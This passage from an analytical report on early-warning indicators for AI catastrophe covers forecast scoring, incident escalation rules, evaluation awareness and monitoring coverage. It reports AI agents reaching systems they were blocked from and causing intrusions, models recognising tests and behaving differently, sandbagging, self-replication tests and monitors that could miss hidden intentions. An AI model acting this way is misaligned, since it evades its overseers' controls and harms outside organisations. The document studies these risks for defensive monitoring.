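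These figures are close enough that the trend is unlikely to come from one odd set of tasks, but the difference between them matters for planning. After two years, a horizon that doubles every 4.2 months would have grown about 52-fold, and one that doubles every 5.7 months about 18-fold. The agreement is also recent, as AISI's own estimate in November 2025 was 8 months.

Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence when both could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an observer thinks a trend is equally likely to reflect real ability or quirks in the tests. If the measures would agree 80% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second, their agreement raises the observer's confidence that the ability is real from 50% to 80%. If the measures share a method, the same quirk could affect both, and they might agree 60% of the time even when the trend comes from quirks.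 Agreement would then raise confidence only to 57%.

The three studies do share a method. Lyptus based its work on METR's time horizons, and all three measure models against the time people take on self-contained tasks. If performance on such tasks is a poor predictor of performance in attacks on defended systems, the studies will be misleading even though they agree. AISI states that its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

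Comparisons also fail for the newest models, which matter most for a warning. AISI has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep scores below the maximum. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. If models got the maximum score on two tests, the tests would agree perfectly but would not show which model was more dangerous.

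Comparing different kinds of evidence would be a more demanding test. If the time horizon and the number of real intrusions per 100,000 test runs rose together, a shared flaw in how testers choose and time tasks could not easily explain both. Anthropic's review provides one such rate, although it covers several models and different tests. To see a trend, companies would have to repeat the search and count the same way each time.

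### Scoring forecasts

Human-level AI has not arrived, so we cannot yet tell which forecasts of its date are right, although some have already proved wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

Evaluators can score forecasts of nearer events, commonly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster follows an indicator and gives an 80% chance that a model will complete a particular simulated attack by June, while another ignores the indicator and says 40%. If a model completes it, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.36. If none does, they score 0.64 and 0.16. The indicator is useful if forecasters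 who follow it have a lower average score over many such questions.

Few published trends would have predicted recent progress well. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and using it as one would have underestimated progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the 8-month trend from November and the 4.7-month trend from February. Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 also looked much too low by March, and AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark scores in Steinhardt's earlier experiment.

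*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, seems to have erred in the other direction. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues consider this revision a healthy response to evidence and think the difference matters little in practice, but it can matter a great deal for preparation. If safeguards take more than two years to build, work that began in early 2026 would finish too late for 2027 but could still finish well before 2030.

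Readers can grade a scenario like this by its pace. Suppose a scenario predicted that a benchmark score would rise by 20 points in the first year, and it rose by 14. Progress would be at 70% of the predicted pace, so an event predicted for 30 months after publication would arrive after about 43 months if the pace stayed the same. But the most important prediction in many such scenarios is that AI will speed up its own development, and results from the early years barely test it. Two scenarios that agree until 2027 and then diverge would receive the same grade in 2026.

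Short-term forecasting may also be a different skill from forecasting a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues note that people can be well calibrated on precise questions about the next few years but badly calibrated on vague questions about the distant future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed on near-term questions, and scoring those answers could not show which group was right about extinction.

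Scoring is still a good way to find forecasters who are consistently too slow to expect change. Suppose a group gives a 10% chance to each of 20 events, and five happen. If the group were well calibrated and the events unrelated, at least five would happen only about 4% of the time. But the events in AI forecasts are often related, since one strong model can settle several questions on the day it comes out. If one release caused all five, they would be little more evidence of poor calibration than a single surprise. The institute's regular expert panel should provide a larger and more varied set of answers to score.

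### Near misses and confirmed harm

Near misses are more common than disasters, so investigators can learn from them before a disaster happens. International aviation rules require states to investigate them without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as evidence about a bank's risks.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show what such evidence can look like. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before it. An internal team noticed some of this behaviour about six weeks before the attack. The monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but staff decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have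 triggered an earlier response".

Two weeks is far less notice than AISI's result gave, but the alert was about these agents misbehaving in this environment, and someone could have acted on it in an hour. Its false-alarm rate is unknown. If OpenAI's staff see 50 similar alerts a year and one comes before an intrusion, stopping the test each time would mean 49 unnecessary stops. That may be acceptable, but to find out, the company would have to record the alerts that led to nothing as carefully as this one.

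*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use? |
| Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did model weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of a model? |
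| Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
| Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it? |
| Spread | Does containing it require several countries to work together? |
| Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that others share? |

Gomez and colleagues tested criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident, alert other countries or developers, or discard it. Of the ten incidents they tried, five met the criteria for escalation, two for an alert and three for being discarded. One of the alerts was for an exposed database at a platform for AI agents, which met the near-miss criterion because it had led to little harm but could have caused severe harm.

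Gomez and colleagues then compared their criteria with the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and concluded that rules requiring confirmed harm detect too little. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The company that notices the theft will probably never see the harm, which happens somewhere else, and the people who could see it may not know about the theft. The law does not require harm when a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls.

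A rule based on confirmed harm would probably not have counted OpenAI's alert of 27 June. The loss-of-control criterion might have applied, since agents were reaching systems that OpenAI had tried to block them from, though an assessor could argue that the company still had control that day.

Escalating before harm occurs will produce more false alarms. Gomez and colleagues limit them by reserving immediate escalation for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see the whole path from cause to harm. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

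The wider criteria also matter when incidents look minor on their own. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also compromised an outside organisation during tests with Irregular, the security company whose test environments were involved in Anthropic's three cases. Irregular stresses that this was not a sophisticated cyber action. Even so, several incidents with a related cause at different companies suggest a weakness in how the industry tests models. Each company sees only its own incidents, so someone has to combine the reports.

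Some harms have no start date. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some would have shown them without ChatGPT. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which track fraud against a baseline and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. An unusual rise in the rate would then be treated as the incident.

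The evidence for the criteria in Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* is thin. Gomez and Machado chose ten incidents and judged them by their own rules, and other assessors might have judged differently. The rules also excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, because investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved, and causation is the first criterion. That plot was the closest the sample came to a biological or chemical near miss. The paper describes near misses as grounds for an alert even if no harm follows, but an incident can fail the causation test before anyone considers whether it was a near miss. A category for unresolved cases would keep them available until investigators know more.

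### When a warning prevents the event

A good warning can look false because it led people to prevent the outcome. In 100 situations, of which 10 would lead to the outcome without precautions, the earlier indicator, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, would raise 26 alarms, 8 of them correct. If officials act on every alarm and their precautions prevent seven of those eight outcomes, only one of the 26 alarms will be followed by the outcome.

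| | Nobody acts | Officials act on every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 26 | 26 |
| Alarms followed by the outcome | 8 | 1 |
| Outcomes without an alarm | 2 | 2 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 33% |
| Share of alarms that look true | 31% | 4% |

Better precautions make the indicator look worse. An official who judged it by the second column might abandon it, and the outcomes would return.

A company can make the mistake of crediting its safeguards with preventing every catastrophe that didn't happen, and nobody can refute the claim from the absence of catastrophes alone. For example, an alleged China-linked espionage group tried to build an automated attack tool with Google's Gemini model but got no further than the attempt, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Google may have prevented an attack, or the tool may never have worked.

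To tell a prevented event from a false alarm, people can measure something the precaution does not affect. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will reduce attacks but not the number of people who try, so a rise in blocked requests would support the warning. Testers can also run the model in a sealed environment without its safeguards. The intrusions of 2026 are informative partly because the companies had turned off some safeguards for their tests that could have hidden what the models would do. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. People can also compare companies that took the precaution with companies that did not, if their models are similar.

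A forecast can also come true because people act on it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip makers adopted it as a target because they expected competitors to keep up with it. If AI companies treated a published trend in time horizons as a pace they had to match, the trend would hold partly because of their efforts, and it could stop holding once they had a reason to slow down.

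### What to write down in advance

Much of this confusion comes from people deciding what an alarm meant after they know what happened. Writing down beforehand what an alarm would mean limits their ability to do this. For the simulated network attack, the record might look like this, with invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | The 32-step attack, ten attempts, 100 million tokens for each |
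| Warning value | At least three complete attacks |
| Outcome | An AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems although nobody told it to attack that organisation |
| Probability after a warning | 40% within a year |
| Probability without a warning | 5% within a year |
| Earlier, milder event | An agent reaches the internet from a closed test environment |
| Precaution and expected effect | Live monitoring of all tests, which should stop four intrusions in five |
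| Search for outcomes | An outside reviewer checks test records every three months |
| Scoring | After one year, against a forecast that ignores the test |

The record has to include the number of attempts because it affects the result. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The model version matters too. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview within weeks of the first, and it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also finished a second simulation that the earlier version could not.

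The outcome should be defined clearly enough for a stranger to judge whether it happened. "AI-enabled cyberattack" is too vague, because analysts could argue for years about whether AI had made a difference. The gap between the outcome's probability with a warning and its probability without one shows how informative the indicator is claimed to be, so a critic can challenge that claim before any result comes in.

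The forecaster should also record the probability that accounts for the precaution. If monitoring stops four intrusions in five, the 40% becomes 8%, and the forecaster should expect a year without an intrusion whether or not the indicator works. The milder event then provides most of the evidence, because monitoring makes an agent's attempts to reach the internet easier to count.

Companies should give the dated record to an outside body, such as an AI safety institute, and add corrections without deleting the original entries. The record should include every alarm and every test that did not trigger one. If companies published only the warnings that came true, even a useless indicator would appear to have a perfect history.

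## How to combine indicators

Even an indicator with a good record misses some dangers and raises some false alarms. Checking it against other indicators can reveal these mistakes, as long as the indicators don't all fail together.

Suppose three indicators warn of the same outcome. Each has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Their errors are independent, so when one misses a danger, the others are no more likely to miss it too. Officials agree to act when at least two of the three fire. If the outcome is coming, the chance that they act is

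(3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³ = 0.384 + 0.512 ≈ 0.90

If it is not coming, the chance is

(3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 ≈ 0.10

The two-of-three rule therefore halves both the misses and the false alarms. Other rules give up one to improve the other.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance that the outcome is coming after an alarm, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% |
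| At least one of three fires | 0.99 | 0.49 | 18% |
| At least two of three fire | 0.90 | 0.10 | 49% |
| All three fire | 0.51 | 0.01 | 88% |
| Any of these rules, if the three always agree | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% |

In the last row, the second and third indicators add nothing, and officials might as well read the first one three times.

Real sets of indicators fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement. Suppose each indicator still has a sensitivity of 0.8, but half of its misses come from one cause that makes all three miss together, such as a model that deliberately fails its tests. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*. In this example, it hides one danger in ten. The two-of-three rule then catches 87% of dangers, and adding more indicators with the same weakness could not raise the figure above 90%.

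### Why AI indicators fail together

Several AI indicators rely on the same benchmarks or the same kind of benchmark. If the answers to a popular benchmark leaked into training data, every index that included it would rise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. The gap was about four months on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and about eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suspects that developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for mainstream benchmarks, though open models may also struggle more with long tasks. A second index of mainstream benchmarks might have closely matched the four-month figure and given readers too much confidence in it.

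Weak prompting or a poor *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps, can also lower many scores at once. After AISI spent two weeks improving both for one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. If a team uses an equally poor setup for its tests of biology, hacking and AI research, all three results will be too low. In the earlier example with a 16-point buffer and scores rising by 2 points a month, a 10-point shortfall would use up five of the eight months of lead time.

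Indicators can also be wrong together because they depend on one company's data. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the staff polls, the counts of agent hours and the ratings of how much research AI leads. If the company left a strong internal model out of its records, several of these figures would be too low. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups estimate research headcount and the division of compute from public sources. These estimates would be rough, but a company's mistakes would be less likely to affect them.

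### When models recognise a test

The most worrying common cause of error is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Question sets, simulated attacks, time horizons and sabotage tests all assume that a model acts in a test much as it would in use. If it doesn't, all of these indicators may be wrong.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. Each model sorted 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of models in ordinary use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

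Testing another developer's models does not avoid the problem of models detecting safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also do this. Weak prompting can distort measurements of this ability, since questions chosen to suit one model understated the ability of others by up to 0.08.

A model that can recognise a test when asked might not think about it unprompted, or might behave the same anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models remark that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. More recent evidence from one model is less reassuring. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task.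 The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement only lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how common it is.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models seem to have often misjudged its purpose. They passed 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting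 malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

Because the error from evaluation awareness can go in either direction, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. They need to know how much awareness changes behaviour, and which way. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test, and of letting that affect a choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. An outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

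For dangerous capabilities, the main fear is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks a model could do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about deliberate underperformance, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search used an automated monitor that reads what models write, so it could have missed a model that hid its intentions.

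At least one indicator for each threat should not depend on a model's behaviour in a test, because the model may recognise the test and act differently. Records of real incidents and figures for compute and spending meet this condition. A model is probably less likely to recognise a trial with novices than a question set, because the novices really need help, but it could still recognise it.

### Coverage and redundancy

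A set of indicators has *coverage* if it tracks every threat and every step in that threat's causal chain. It has *redundancy* if it tracks each of these in more than one independent way. For example, three virology question sets don't cover cyberattacks, and they provide little redundancy in biology because they share a method and could all be misleading about laboratory skill.

It is usually better to have one indicator for each threat before adding more for any of them. Suppose two threats are equally likely. With three independent indicators on one threat, officials catch 90% of its cases and none of the other's, or 45% overall. With one indicator on each threat, they catch 80% overall using only two indicators.

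An average over the steps within a threat can also hide most of a change in danger. AISI tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet, which involves obtaining money and computing power, copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. The best models of 2025 did well on simplified versions of the early steps and badly on the later ones. If a model succeeds at four steps 90%, 90%, 20% and 20% of the time, its average is 55%, but its chance of completing all four is only 3%, assuming the steps are independent. If the two weak steps improve to 60%, the average rises to 75%, while the chance of completing all four rises to 29%.

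### An example set of eight indicators

The set below uses indicators from earlier sections.

| Indicator | Outcome | Lead time | Cost | Who measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and laboratory questions | A model can help a novice make a pathogen | Long, with many false alarms | Low | AISI and other testers | Models already outscore most experts |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Same | None for the models tested | Very high | Independent researchers | Models may be obsolete by the end |
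| Simulated network attack | An agent can break into an organisation unaided | At most 13 weeks in the Hugging Face case | Moderate | AISI | No active defenders |
| Time horizon | AI can carry out long research projects | Months, if the trend holds | Moderate | METR | Few long tasks, and cheating |
| Acceleration of a capability index over 12 months | AI progress speeds up sharply | None for the speed-up, some for its effects | Low | Epoch AI for public models, companies for internal ones | Choice of baseline |
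| Share of AI research that AI leads | Same | Unknown | Low once records exist | Companies | Companies rate themselves |
| Unauthorised actions per 100,000 agent runs | Agents escape control | About two weeks for one alert in 2026 | Moderate | Companies | Depends on how hard they search |
| Share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | Same | Possibly months | High | Companies, with outside evaluators | Silent on how often models attempt it |

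Eight indicators look like a lot until they are sorted by threat. AISI's trends report is a useful comparison.

| Threat | Indicators in the example set | What AISI's report includes |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon | 2 | Questions, protocols, troubleshooting, studies with novices |
| Chemical weapons | 0 | Questions, troubleshooting |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | Graded tasks, part of a simulated network attack |
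| Mass persuasion | 0 | Experiments on political attitudes |
| AI speeds up AI research | 3 | Simplified research tasks |
| Agents escape control | 2 | Self-replication tests, checks for sandbagging |
| Outsiders steal model weights | 0 | None |

The numbers make the example set look better than it is. Two of the three indicators for AI research depend on company data once internal models matter, and both indicators for loss of control depend on the quality of a company's monitoring. The two biology indicators are the best pair, since one tests the model alone and the other tests people using it. But no indicator in the set tracks how many people are trying to make a weapon, which companies could partly measure from the requests they block.

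Two of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Testers could add a set of chemistry questions, and they could measure people's attitudes before and after they talk to a model, as AISI does. Weight theft depends more on a company's security than on what its models can do, so it needs another kind of measurement, such as hiring attackers to try to reach the weights.

### Two published monitoring sets

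The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its report on 18 December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems and covers more threats than the example set. Its evidence on biology is also more redundant. AISI found that models outscored biologists with doctorates on written questions and troubleshooting, checked in a laboratory that some of the protocols the models wrote would work, and ran studies with people. Compared with people who had only the internet, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

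The report also tracks how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, which affect risk separately from the model's capabilities. For two systems released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A set of indicators that measured only capabilities would have missed that improvement.

As a warning system, though, the report has several gaps. It does not link any reading to an action. It does not measure how AI is changing work inside the companies, where a speed-up in AI research would begin. AISI ran most of the tests itself, so a weakness in its prompting would affect the results for several threats at once. AISI often could not fine-tune the models it tested, and it acknowledges that it may underestimate what they can do. An occasional report also goes out of date quickly, and AISI shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks only two months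 after this one.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built its AI Capability Indicators for purposes other than early warning. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and the manipulation of objects. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, and at level 5 AI matches every aspect of the human ability. All nine ratings were 2 or 3. The OECD released them on 3 June 2025, but they describe AI in November 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model. It planned a first update for early 2026.

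These scales would give poor warning of a catastrophe. None of them corresponds to a threat, and a system earns a rating only if it has most of the abilities at that level "consistently and reliably". That rule keeps false alarms low, but it would delay any warning about a model that can help with a weapon one time in five. The nine scales are also not independent. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently, lowers the ratings for both language and problem solving, so a fix could raise several ratings together. The OECD uses the scales to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI, and months of advance warning matter less for that purpose.

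Designers of early-warning systems could borrow two ideas from the OECD's work on measuring AI capabilities. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* points out that human abilities change little over time, so a scale based on them stays meaningful when a benchmark saturates. The OECD also planned a monthly survey of experts, which might reveal when researchers start work on an ability that had seemed too difficult, before there is a finished model to test.

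### When indicators disagree

Indicators may seem to conflict because they measure different things. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Which figure matters depends on the threat. A criminal who can retry an attack after each failure needs a model that succeeds half the time, while a company that leaves an agent to run research overnight needs one that rarely fails.

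According to The Decoder, METR warns that measuring what AI can do on its own shows very little about how much it speeds up human researchers.

If the indicators bear on the same outcome, Bayes' rule gives a better answer than a vote. With the sensitivity and false-alarm rate used above, each indicator that fires multiplies the odds by 4 and each that stays silent divides them by 4. Starting from a probability of 10%, officials should revise their estimate to 88% if all three fire, 31% if two do, 3% if one does and 0.2% if none does. Two alarms out of three therefore change the odds by the same factor as one alarm from a single indicator. The 49% in the first table was an average over cases with two alarms and cases with three, so a rule that checks only whether at least two indicators fired discards useful information.

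The calculation also shows how much weight to give an indicator that does not fire. Suppose a virology question set fires, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to 31%, and a laboratory trial then finds nothing. If the trial has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the probability falls to about 4%. If its sensitivity is only 0.36, as it was for detecting a doubling of the odds of success in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the probability falls only to 23%. A company would be wrong to cite the weak trial as proof that the first alarm was false.

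Some conflicts between indicators need another experiment to resolve them. In AISI's internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The studies used different tasks, and AISI has published few details. Running one group's tasks with the other's participants and models would show whether the tasks explain the difference. Until then, officials should prepare as if the more dangerous result is correct wherever preparation is inexpensive.

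### A few measures or a long dashboard

Sarma and colleagues argue that comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure, and they want people to track many signals in real time. But false alarms accumulate as indicators are added. If a dashboard has 20 independent indicators, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, at least one will fire falsely 64% of the time. With eight indicators, the figure is 34%. Officials who see an alarm on most days will soon stop responding, and anyone who wants to argue for or against action can find an indicator to support their case.

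Each indicator also needs people who understand how it fails. Researchers know a lot about the weaknesses of METR's time horizon because several groups have analyzed it in detail, which nobody could do for 50 measures. Similarly, the OECD uses nine broad abilities because a list of the thousands of tasks in a modern economy is too hard to understand.

A short list of indicators is easier for companies to train towards, and it may leave a whole threat unwatched. Some warnings also appear only when two indicators are read together. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company where AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increase, though either change alone might be harmless.

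Two or three well-understood indicators with different weaknesses are enough for one threat, and a fourth that uses the same benchmarks adds little except false alarms. But this is no reason to leave a threat without any indicators, so the example set should grow to about 11, with additions for chemical weapons, persuasion and weight theft before anyone adds another measure of AI research. Testers can keep further data, such as scores on individual tasks, to work out why an alarm went off, without letting each figure trigger its own alarm.

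A set of indicators also needs a rule for when to retire one. The virology questions may no longer be useful, since nearly every new leading model will pass them. But dropping them now would leave only one indicator for the biological threat, and a very expensive one, so testers should first build a harder replacement.
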